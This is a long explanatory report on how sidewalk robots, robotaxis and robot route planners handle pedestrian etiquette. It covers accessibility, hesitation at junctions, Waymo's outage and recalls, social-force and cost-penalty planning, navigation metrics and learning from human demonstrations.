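Average delays are a poor measure of how robots affect people who can't make the usual adjustments. People can walk in single file along a kerb or swerve at the last moment only if they notice the robot and can move sideways. A wheelchair user can't turn sideways to squeeze past a lamp post, and often can't leave the sidewalk except at a ramp.

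There is little direct evidence about how sidewalk robots affect people with disabilities. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw anyone with a disability or mobility equipment near the robots in Pittsburgh, but they spoke to one woman in a wheelchair who had met a robot on a crosswalk. She liked its face and rated it five out of five for safety, because it would stop before reaching her and wait until she had moved.

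Waiting for the person to move first works less well where there is only one way through. During a pilot in Pittsburgh, a delivery robot blocked access to a curb cut, the small ramp between the road and the sidewalk. If a robot waits there, a wheelchair user may be stuck in the road. Most other pedestrians could step up onto the sidewalk beside it and would hardly be delayed.

Robots may be especially likely to stop at sidewalk ramps and tactile paving, the raised surface that guides blind pedestrians. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin saw robots stall at ramps, and tactile paving repeatedly disrupted the robots' routes. A robot stuck there blocks the people who depend on these features. How long it stays there also matters. Members of Pittsburgh's task force on disabilities objected to a rule that gave companies up to an hour to remove a badly parked scooter, and an immobile robot would be just as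 much in the way.

There is even less evidence about blind pedestrians, but some difficulties are foreseeable. They can't see a robot slow down, so they may miss a stop that everyone else understands. Starship's robots chirp when they are close to somebody, though Gehrke and colleagues warn that this may come too late for cyclists and wheelchair users moving faster than walking pace. A blind pedestrian can tell from the chirp that a robot is nearby, but not which side of it is free. The recorded request in Seoul, "let me pass," has the same weakness because it doesn't indicate which way to move.

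Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their two fieldworkers has a physical, visual or hearing impairment, and that this shaped what they noticed. Weinberg and colleagues recommend that disabled people take part in designing and testing the robots. Even before then, a company that already maps the sidewalks could mark ramps and tactile paving as places where a robot should stop only if it has to, and have it back away when somebody needs to get through.

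## How well do driverless cars handle yielding and human signals?

Robotaxis injure people much less often than human drivers do, but they still have trouble when people work out who goes first or when someone overrules the signs. A sidewalk robot that stops at the wrong moment usually delays a pedestrian by a few seconds, whereas a car blocks a lane and can run someone over if it then starts moving again at the wrong moment.

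### A family at the kerb

*The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while trying out self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one scene from the footage in detail.

A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. This looks like an offer to let the family cross, but the two adults wave the car on. A human driver would probably have nodded and driven past within a couple of seconds. Instead, the car stops right next to the family and stays there for 11 seconds.

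By now the family has good reason to think the car is waiting for them to cross. They start to cross, but the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. A passenger in the back then opens the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

At an ordinary walking pace, the family could have crossed two lanes twice in those 11 seconds. The video doesn't show why the car moved when it did. Its software may have predicted people's movements from their recent ones. If so, it would have predicted that a family that had stood still for ten seconds would stay there.

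This is the same *halting problem* that the airport cleaning robots had. The car didn't respond to the wave, and the family couldn't tell what its stop meant. The passenger's apology made the car's behaviour accountable in Garfinkel's sense, since it told the family what they had been dealing with. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their distance in California without a rider, so often no passenger is there to apologise.

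The footage can't show how common such scenes are, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, and the researchers studied selected sequences closely instead of counting how often they occur. All of it also dates from 2023 or earlier, before robotaxis used their current software.

### Pedestrians who make way

Pedestrians can prevent this kind of confusion by making it obvious that the vehicle should go first. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) analysed eight hours of video, recorded in 2016 and 2017, from a self-driving shuttle in the old town of Sion, Switzerland. The shuttle followed a fixed route at up to 20 kilometres per hour and stopped for any unexpected obstacle. One street on the route is 2.40 metres wide, which leaves the 2.11-metre-wide shuttle about 15 centimetres on either side.

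In one recording, a pedestrian about to enter this street notices the shuttle, steps behind the corner and turns to face its path. A woman just leaving the street seems unaware that the shuttle is behind her. She looks at the waiting pedestrian, then glances over her shoulder about half a second later and sees the shuttle. She could tell from the way the pedestrian was standing that something was coming.

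Mlynář and colleagues found 35 cases of pedestrians stopping aside like this. They chose the cases to show how the practice works, so the number is not a good measure of how often people made way. A human operator, required on board by Swiss law, routinely thanked pedestrians with a wave or a smile. Pedestrians could tell from this that somebody had seen them and that the shuttle was going to use the space.

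An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to smile at a pedestrian who steps aside, so the pedestrian has to watch whether the car goes ahead. It is also hard for software to recognise when someone is giving way, because a person who stops beside a narrow street may be letting the car pass or just looking at an unusual vehicle.

### Hesitation as a signal

At an American four-way stop, there is usually enough room for everyone, but drivers have to agree on the order. Brown filmed self-driving cars at these junctions, and in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* he describes how a car would drive up, stop, and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When it set off, another car sometimes did so at the same moment, and the self-driving car stopped again.

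Human drivers often read a slight roll forward as a claim to go next and a slight slowing as an offer to wait. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, adds that drivers combine such signals to accept offers, make requests and show urgency. A driverless car that stands still when its turn comes therefore seems to be offering to wait, even though its engineers never meant it to. If it sets off just as someone accepts, it withdraws that offer.

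Hannah Pelikan, who has spent long periods riding and filming self-driving shuttle buses, concludes that human interaction has no "time-out mode". People interpret a car's stop even when it happens only because the software is still computing its next move. She argues that a car should detect when people are making space for it and accelerate quickly enough to use that space.

### Can a light or a screen explain what the car is doing?

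Engineers have designed displays that show a driverless car's next move, and researchers have tested them with pedestrians. Mlynář and colleagues, who cite several of these studies, point out that a competent car has to show what it is about to do and also recognise what other people are doing or about to do. A display helps only with the first. A sign saying "waiting for you" might have persuaded the family at the kerb to cross sooner, but it would not have helped the software interpret their wave.

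While a car is still moving, pedestrians can get most of the information they need from its motion, whether or not they can see a driver. The shuttle in Sion did not display its next movements, and people still knew when to step aside. A display would improve on this only if pedestrians could read it from farther away than they can see the car braking, and it would do harm if it contradicted the braking.

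A display could add more once the car has stopped, because a stationary car gives no clue about what it will do next. Cars' existing lights don't convey this well. Fortune (2025) reported that when a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymos stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking. Drivers behind them could tell that something was wrong, but not when the cars would move again.

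A separate light showing that a driverless car is "waiting for remote help" would at least let other road users know to go around it. The light would also be safer than a sign telling pedestrians to cross, which they might take to mean that the next lane is safe too.

### The San Francisco outage

The power cut on 20 December affected nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent a request for remote staff to confirm that its choice was safe, and during the outage these requests came faster than staff could answer them.

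Having cars ask remote staff for help can work well on ordinary days but fail suddenly when many cars meet the same difficulty. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 come in every minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If 25 come in, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about one stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have been stuck behind others. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The same car may have stalled more than once, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide at the time.

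Somebody had to retrieve a car manually in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Human drivers can see that the car in front has to back up before anyone else can move, and will often wave to one another until it does.

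The cars appropriately treated intersections with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. But a four-way stop only works if drivers take their turns promptly, and a car that has to request permission first can't do that.

### Making cars less hesitant

After the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Making a car more assertive can reduce the hesitation Brown describes, but how much risk it adds depends on how engineers do it.

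Suppose a car and a pedestrian have both stopped, and the software estimates the probability P that the pedestrian is letting the car go. The penalty is 1 point for waiting needlessly and 99 points for setting off while the pedestrian is also starting to cross. The average penalty is then P × 1 for waiting and (1 − P) × 99 for going, so going has the lower average penalty only if P is above 99%.

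Engineers who find the car too timid could raise the penalty for needless waiting to 5 points. The car would then go whenever P is above about 95%. It would hesitate less, but it would also set off more often when the pedestrian is about to move. Engineers could instead improve the estimate of P. If software recognised that the two adults at the kerb were waving the car on, P would rise close to 100% and the car could drive on at once without accepting any more risk. Knowing about a power cut may help in a similar way, because it explains why the lights are dark.

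Better predictions don't always make driverless cars behave better, though. In late 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which the law forbids because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

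Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on to make way for it, because the software wrongly determined that they were holding it up. They followed a rule of courtesy when a more important legal rule required them to stay stopped. The courtesy rule had apparently not caused this problem before the release.

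The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. In such a recall, the company usually updates the software remotely and the cars stay in service. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It changed the software so that the cars would prioritize staying stopped for the bus, and had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

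### When a person overrules the signs

A police officer in a junction can order a driver to go through a red light or stop at a green one. The officer's gesture may look just like a pedestrian's wave from the kerb, which is only an offer that the driver can decline. Software therefore has to recognise who is waving as well as what the wave means. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if somebody who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. People could easily misuse a car that obeyed everyone, but if it obeyed only people in uniform, it would ignore a passer-by trying to direct traffic at the scene of a crash.

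On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall concerning junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

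A person who loses sight of the officer behind a passing truck still remembers the instruction. A driverless car's software has to keep the instruction in force until the officer cancels it, even if the officer is out of the camera's view and the traffic light is green. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The second recall filed that day concerned closed freeway lanes, which had been a problem for months. Waymo had already suspended its freeway rides and filed a recall after similar incidents in May. According to the defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the problem occurred because the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

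Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July after updating its software, but its cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company released another update on 6 November to reduce the problem. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

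Cones are a standard sign, but a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco encountered a situation with hardly any signs. Highway patrol officers were conducting a *traffic break*, in which a patrol car with flashing lights zigzags slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

Hogan admits to also being confused when first encountering a traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Human drivers can infer from the flashing lights and everyone else's behaviour that they should not pass. A planner that treats the patrol car as another slow vehicle may rate overtaking as the best option. Software could also use the other cars' behaviour as a clue, because if every car has fallen back behind a patrol car, there is probably a reason.

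California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's statement, which called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, and had continued to do so despite the corrections made after May. Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too.

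To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. The recall for closed lanes covers all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, the company was still working on a fix that would let them return to freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

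### A safe car can still confuse people

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, driven in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. The cars were involved in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

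An earlier analysis by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent analysis by an insurer-funded research institute, broadly supports these results. Its researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, or one every 780,000 miles.

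These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, such as when a Waymo makes a confusing stop and the driver behind runs into it, injuring people. The low numbers are therefore evidence that hesitation seldom leads to injuries in crashes with the car itself. They probably exclude crashes in which a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, and they don't measure lost time.

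Most of the incidents described here involved no collision, so they don't count toward crash rates. The family jumped out of the way, the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the cars that passed school buses or entered construction zones hit nobody. A fleet could even lower its crash rate by having its cars stop whenever the right move was unclear, leaving everyone else to work out what to do.

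A crash can also happen without anyone misreading a signal. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles (27 kilometres) per hour hit a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the student had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two of the waiting vehicles. The Waymo braked before hitting the student, who fell and then walked to the kerb.

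Knowing what people usually do might have helped even though there was no gesture to interpret and no question of who should go first. Many drivers slow down beside a row of cars outside a school because they expect a child to run out. Safety and social fluency overlap here, although a car can do well on one and badly on the other.

To measure social fluency, researchers would have to record behavior that doesn't cause collisions, such as how long other people wait for the car and how often a pedestrian starts to cross and then steps back. They would need the same data for human drivers at the same junctions. Human drivers sometimes set a low standard. For example, most drivers around St. Paul initially failed to stop at crosswalks. A robotaxi could stop far more often than they did and still leave more pedestrians unsure whether it would stay stopped.

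## How is etiquette written into a robot's route planner, and how is it scored?

To build an unwritten rule into a route planner, an engineer has to turn it into something the planner can calculate with, usually a force, a penalty or a blocked patch of floor. This works fairly well for personal distance but is harder for rules about who belongs together and whose turn it is. A robot can break those rules and still do well on the usual test scores, because when it pushes into a queue it may take the shortest route and touch nobody.

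### The social force model

Helbing and Molnár (1995) proposed in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* that people walk as if several forces were acting on them. The forces stand for motives, such as wanting to get somewhere or to keep away from strangers. Added together, they give the walker's acceleration:

acceleration = pull to the goal + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random variation

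The pull to the goal is (v₀e − v)/τ, where v₀ is the person's preferred walking speed, e is the direction to the destination, v is the current velocity and τ is the time the person takes to correct a deviation. Helbing and Molnár used an average v₀ of 1.34 metres per second and a τ of half a second. The pull on someone standing still is therefore about 2.7 metres per second squared, and it fades to zero as they reach the speed and direction they want.

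Repulsion from other people falls off exponentially with distance. With Helbing and Molnár's values, a person r metres away produces a repulsion of 7 × e^(−r/0.3) metres per second squared, which is about 1.3 at half a metre, 0.25 at one metre and less than 0.01 at two metres. The zone of repulsion around a walking person is an ellipse that stretches forward to leave room for their next step. People outside a pedestrian's 200-degree field of view repel that pedestrian half as strongly.

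Walls repel walkers in the same way, and more strongly at close range. Attractive forces pull walkers towards friends, street performers or shop windows, and weaken as the walkers lose interest. The random term covers cases such as when a walker could pass an obstacle equally well on either side.

Simulated pedestrians who followed this equation formed lanes, about four on a walkway 10 metres wide. At a narrow door, the two sides took turns, with several people going through before the direction switched. Nobody had programmed either behaviour. But the equation doesn't distinguish left from right, so it can't produce a local preference for one side.

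A robot can use the same equation, with its delivery address as the goal, but the 1995 values would make it swerve much later than a person. Under those values, repulsion from a standing person drops to about a third with every additional 0.3 metres. In the Bordeaux corridor experiment, people's response to someone standing ahead took about 1.25 metres to drop that much.

The model also does not represent queues. Suppose the people in a line stand 1.5 metres apart and the robot's goal is on the other side. As the robot enters a gap, the two neighbours' repulsions push it back a little, but the pull to the goal is several times stronger. In the middle of the gap the repulsions cancel out, and the robot continues through the line.

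### Putting a price on rudeness

An engineer can use penalties to rule out such a gap explicitly. Many planners divide the floor into small squares and rank routes by distance plus a penalty for each square entered, so an engineer can discourage a route by raising the penalties on the squares it crosses.

For personal space, engineers often start from the anthropologist Edward Hall's distances. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, give these as 0.45 metres for intimate space and 1.2 metres for personal space. Engineers keep a robot from splitting a group by raising the penalty for the squares between the group's members, and keep it on the local side of a corridor by raising the penalty for the other half.

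Banisetty, Forer and colleagues (2019), in *Socially-Aware Navigation*, penalised a robot for coming within 1.5 metres of a person. The penalty is e^(1/d), where d is the distance in metres, so it rises from about 2 at the edge of the zone to 2.7 at one metre and 7.4 at half a metre. In a simulated hallway, their robot passed a person at 1.39 metres, while one with an ordinary planner passed at 0.9 metres. Their robot drove only 30 centimetres farther and took 1.2 seconds longer.

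Whether a robot cuts through a queue can depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose it can reach a counter by a 6-metre route that cuts through the line or a 9-metre route that goes round to the back. Each metre adds 1 point to a route's score, cutting through adds a penalty of p points, and the planner picks the route with the lower total. The totals are 6 + p and 9, so the robot goes round only if p is more than 3.

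With a penalty of 2, the robot cuts in, because the total for that route is 8 and the total for going round is 9. A penalty of 5 is enough to prevent this in this room. But if the line grows until the way round is 12 metres, the robot cuts in again, because 11 is less than 12, although the people in the line would probably still object.

A penalty of 100 prevents this but causes a different problem. When a line stretches right across a corridor, people usually step back to let others cross, but the robot will take any detour of up to 106 metres instead, perhaps through another part of the building. If there is no other route, the robot will cross even with a very high penalty, but it will get stuck if an engineer has forbidden crossing altogether.

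Engineers can recover such weights from recordings of people instead of guessing them. But Banisetty and colleagues argue that a weighted sum can miss a sensible compromise whatever the weights are. Take three routes:

| Route | Delay | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight past people | 0 | 10 |
| Small detour | 6 | 6 |
| Large detour | 10 | 0 |

If each point of intrusion counts w times as much as a point of delay, the straight route totals 10w, the small detour 6 + 6w and the large detour 10. The small detour beats the straight route only if w is above 1.5, and it beats the large detour only if w is below 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the planner always picks either the straight route or the large detour. Banisetty and colleagues therefore transform the scores before adding them, so that compromises like the small detour can be chosen. Their planner repeats the comparison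 every tenth of a second.

### The freezing robot problem

Penalties work only if some acceptable route exists. In a crowd, a planner may find none and stop the robot, even though a person would get through. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in 2010.

Uncertain forecasts are one reason a route planner may find no clear path. If a forecast of a pedestrian's velocity can be off by 0.3 metres per second in any direction, then after five seconds the person could be anywhere in a circle 3 metres across. Four such circles side by side block a hall 12 metres wide.

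*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not be enough to get a robot through a crowd. If four friends walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, filling a corridor, a planner that assumes they will keep going exactly as they are will never find a gap. People get through because the others turn a shoulder or drop back. The planner misses this because it leaves out how people respond to the robot's approach.

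Trautman's solution forecasts everyone's movements together, including the robot's. The software generates many combinations of possible paths and gives a low weight to any combination in which two paths come too close at the same moment. In the combinations with higher weights, the people and the robot steer around one another. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination, then the software repeats the process with new measurements.

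Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross 6 metres of lunchtime crowd. People hardly noticed its first, slimmer body, so the researchers made it as bulky as a human torso and added a sun hat. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, an operator stopped it and the run was counted as unsafe.

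The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while the best cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108. The researchers describe this as a threefold improvement, but a larger share of the cooperative planner's runs took place in thin crowds. If it had been tested at the same mix of crowd densities as the other planner, and its unsafe rate at each density had stayed the same, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, which is still half the other planner's rate. The robot tended to creep along the walls to avoid people when it used the planner that ignored cooperation.

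A more cautious planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe but made no progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, the cooperative planner failed too. Trautman and colleagues also noticed that people found a stopped robot hard to understand. The cooperative robot turned on the spot while it looked for a way through, which showed people that it was switched on and trying to get past.

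Several planners assume that the robot and the pedestrian will each do half of the avoiding. This is risky because, as *TASC* (2026) points out, real pedestrians don't reliably do their half. If the two need to move 80 centimetres apart, the robot moves 40 and leaves the other 40 to the pedestrian. Somebody who is looking at a phone, is blind or has no room to move may not move that far.

Constant replanning limits the harm from a wrong prediction if the robot is slow. The cafeteria robot could stop within half a second and apparently drove no faster than 0.3 metres per second. A delivery robot at walking pace has much less time to correct an error. Its planner should therefore stop predicting cooperation as soon as a person fails to respond, and should never predict it from people who clearly can't move aside. Otherwise the engineers have built a forecast that relies on bystanders to do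 the work of accommodating the robot.

Freezing is still a problem in 2026, including for robots that learn to drive from examples. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a sidewalk robot that repeatedly stopped in a narrow passage between pedestrians and other robots until somebody intervened. At a crosswalk, it waited for a stationary pedestrian instead of edging forward or moving to a different spot.

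### Showing which way the robot will go

People can only make room for a robot in time if they can tell where it is heading. Roboticists call motion *legible* if it lets onlookers infer the robot's goal, or which side it will pass on. Francis and colleagues, citing work by Anca Dragan, distinguish legible motion from predictable motion. A robot that swings far to the right while a person is still some way off leaves its usual, efficient path but makes its intention obvious.

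A personal-space penalty alone encourages a robot to turn aside late. In the hallway test by Banisetty and colleagues, the robot kept a polite distance but began to turn only 1.5 metres from the person, exactly where the penalty started. At the robot's average speed, it and a person walking towards it at an ordinary pace would close that gap in about 0.9 seconds. Goffman estimated that people start checking each other about two seconds before they meet.

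An engineer can correct this by starting the penalty farther away, or by adding a penalty for every moment in which it is unclear which side the robot will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that the effect of legible motion in hallways depends partly on whether the person is distracted. People may also need to learn a robot's signals. Francis and colleagues mention an experiment in which people and a robot got in each other's way less often in a hallway after the robot had demonstrated how it signalled.

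### Planners that join a queue

A robot needs more than personal-space penalties to find the end of a queue. The planner of Banisetty and colleagues fits a straight line through the positions of the people waiting, then draws a circle around the last person with a comfortable distance as its radius. The circle crosses the line at two points, and the robot heads for the one farther from the counter.

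In simulation, an ordinary planner drove the robot to a spot beside the person at the front of a queue or between the first two people, while the etiquette-aware planner took it to the back. The etiquette-aware planner also took a real robot to the back of a queue at a doorway. These were demonstrations, so there is no failure rate. The queue also had to be identified as one beforehand.

In *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024) trained a neural network to recognise social situations from a map of an area 24 metres square, marked only with the positions of people and the robot's goal. If the people are queuing for that goal, the network draws a U-shaped barrier around them that is open at the back. If they are standing in groups and talking, it fills in the gaps between them. An ordinary planner then treats the barriers much like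 walls, so when there is a queue, the robot can reach its goal only by entering the line from the back.

The researchers used a computer program to generate 500,000 training maps. The program placed each barrier first and then put people inside it. The network had to learn the harder reverse step of looking at where people are and working out where the barrier belongs. Training took about half an hour.

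The network drew usable barriers for 95.75% of 400 test maps with queues, 98.67% of 300 with groups and 97.33% of 300 with both. It had trained on queues of up to five people but also handled queues of up to fifteen. But the test maps came from the same kind of program as the training maps and contained only straight queues. The network often failed when somebody stood more than a metre off the queue's centre line, and started to fail when people stood about 3 metres apart. It sometimes mistook a group near the counter for a second queue.

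Real café queues bend around tables and leave gaps for passers-by, so the success rate there would probably be lower. The system did work on a real robot in staged queues. The researchers had to make it remember people it had seen, because once the robot joined the line, the person in front blocked its view of the others.

A year later, Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2025), in *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning*, gave the planner a way to anticipate the penalty for cutting in. They started from A*, a standard search method that ranks each possible position by the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the cost still to come. They added the same two quantities for social costs:

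total = travel so far + travel to come + w × (social cost so far + social cost to come)

A simulated robot learned to estimate the last term by trial and error, receiving a penalty whenever it crossed an invisible barrier around the line. The planner used this estimate only where it was high enough to suggest a queue. After training on a 30-by-30 grid with two people in line, the robot also found the back of the line on a 100-by-100 grid.

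The researchers call these results preliminary and give no success rate. They assumed that the robot knew exactly who was in the queue and that an engineer had already defined what counted as cutting in, so the robot learned only to predict when it would be penalized. The weight w also brings back the earlier problem, because if it is too low, the planner will still choose cutting in over a long enough detour.

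### Eight principles and what the scores measure

Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it is no worse, or even better. They list eight principles, and the last column of the table gives the closest measures for each from their recommended set of computed scores.

| Principle | Example | Closest measures |
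|---|---|---|
| Safety | Not hitting people or property | Collisions, time to collision |
| Comfort | Keeping a distance, moving smoothly | Closest distance, jerkiness |
| Legibility | Showing early which side it will take | None |
| Politeness | Not cutting people off | None |
| Social competency | Keeping to the local side, taking turns | None |
| Understanding others | Noticing that two people are in conversation | None |
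| Proactivity | Resolving a deadlock at a doorway | Time spent stalled |
| Context | Hurrying with an emergency drug | None |

The robot optimises the first seven principles, weighting each according to context. A robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor may pass people more closely than one delivering mail in the same corridor. Francis and colleagues regard surveys of the people involved as the best test of social behaviour, and recommend the computed scores because surveys are slow and expensive. A gap in the last column therefore doesn't mean that they overlooked the principle.

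Most of the recommended scores track whether the robot arrived, how long it took, how far it drove, how smoothly it moved and how close it came to people. The campus study in Arizona used a related measure, post-encroachment time. A common efficiency score is *success weighted by path length*. A robot gets 0 if it fails; otherwise it gets the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took.

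Judged by these scores alone, a robot that cuts through the queue at the counter beats one that waits its turn. Suppose the first robot drives 6 metres straight through a gap between two people, 75 centimetres from each. It arrives, hits nobody and stays outside the 0.5-metre limit used in one common measure of personal space. Its efficiency score is 6/6 = 1, the best possible. The second robot drives 9 metres to the back of the line and waits. It does no better on collisions or personal space, scores only 6/9 = 0.67 on efficiency and takes far longer.

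A robot can also have a low collision count because the people around it keep out of its way. Francis and colleagues describe robots that had good safety records around their developers but collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned to avoid the robots without realising it.

*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the work of avoiding a collision each party does. In a simulated crowd, a robot that never changed course left about 99% of this work to the people. A robot with a short-sighted planner did about 3% itself, and one that followed the social force model did about 33%. The measure would detect a robot that pushes through a crowd, but not one that jumps the queue at a counter, because nobody has to step aside for it.

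In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared the usual scores with people's opinions. They recorded a robot among people in 24 laboratory runs and calculated eleven common metrics for each. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. The researchers concluded that the metrics reflected some of these judgements but left out important subjective factors. Even the ratings may miss poor legibility, because movements that are clear from above can confuse someone standing in front of the robot.

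Researchers can also derive a score directly from such ratings. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected 4,402 ratings of mostly simulated robot trajectories and trained a network to predict the ratings. They left out raters who contradicted themselves or differed too much from the average, which makes the remaining ratings easier to predict.

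The trajectories all show robots driving to a point in a fairly small indoor area. A score learned from them could penalise queue-jumping only if the raters had seen enough examples of it and rated them poorly. Until someone collects such examples, it is more reliable to send the robot to a counter where people are queuing and ask them how it behaved.

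## Can a machine learn etiquette by watching people?

Engineers can record how people move among one another and have a machine learn from the recordings, instead of guessing how large a penalty to give a rude shortcut. Robots have learned this way which side to pass on and what distance is comfortable. Rules that people often break and exceptions that rarely come up are harder to learn.

### Copying an action or inferring a cost

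*Imitation* trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Each training example pairs what the sensors registered at one moment with what the demonstrator did next. A neural network predicts the action, and training adjusts the network until its predictions are, on average, close to the recorded actions. If operators usually steer a robot to the right when someone appears four metres ahead, the policy will do the same. It may also copy a swerve that an operator made to avoid a puddle, because the examples don't include the operator's reasons.

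*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so a planner can use the inferred costs just like hand-set ones, even in a corridor where nobody has made a recording.

The difficulty is that many cost functions fit the same behaviour. If every path costs nothing, all paths are equally good, and whatever people did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the model that matches the recordings on average and otherwise favours no path over another. In this model, the probability of a path is

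P(path) = e^(−cost) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and each additional point of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The cost is a weighted sum of *features*, such as travel time, closeness to other people and the side on which the walker passes.

Learning means finding the weights. The software starts with a guess, calculates how the model's walkers would behave on average, and compares this with the recordings. If the simulated walkers come closer to one another than the real ones did, the software raises the penalty for closeness. It repeats this until the averages match.

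Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On trips the software had not learned from, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest roads.

### What an 80% habit is worth

Suppose walkers pass on the right 80% of the time, and the left and right paths are otherwise equal. By the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference in cost:

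cost of left − cost of right = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The robot's planner determines how it uses this number. If the planner picks paths at random with the model's probabilities, the robot goes right 80% of the time. If the planner picks the path with the lowest penalty, the robot always goes right. Suppose somebody with a stroller is standing on the right, which adds 2 points to that path's penalty. The left path's penalty is then about 0.61 points lower, so a robot with the second planner always goes left, while a robot with the first goes left 65% of the time.

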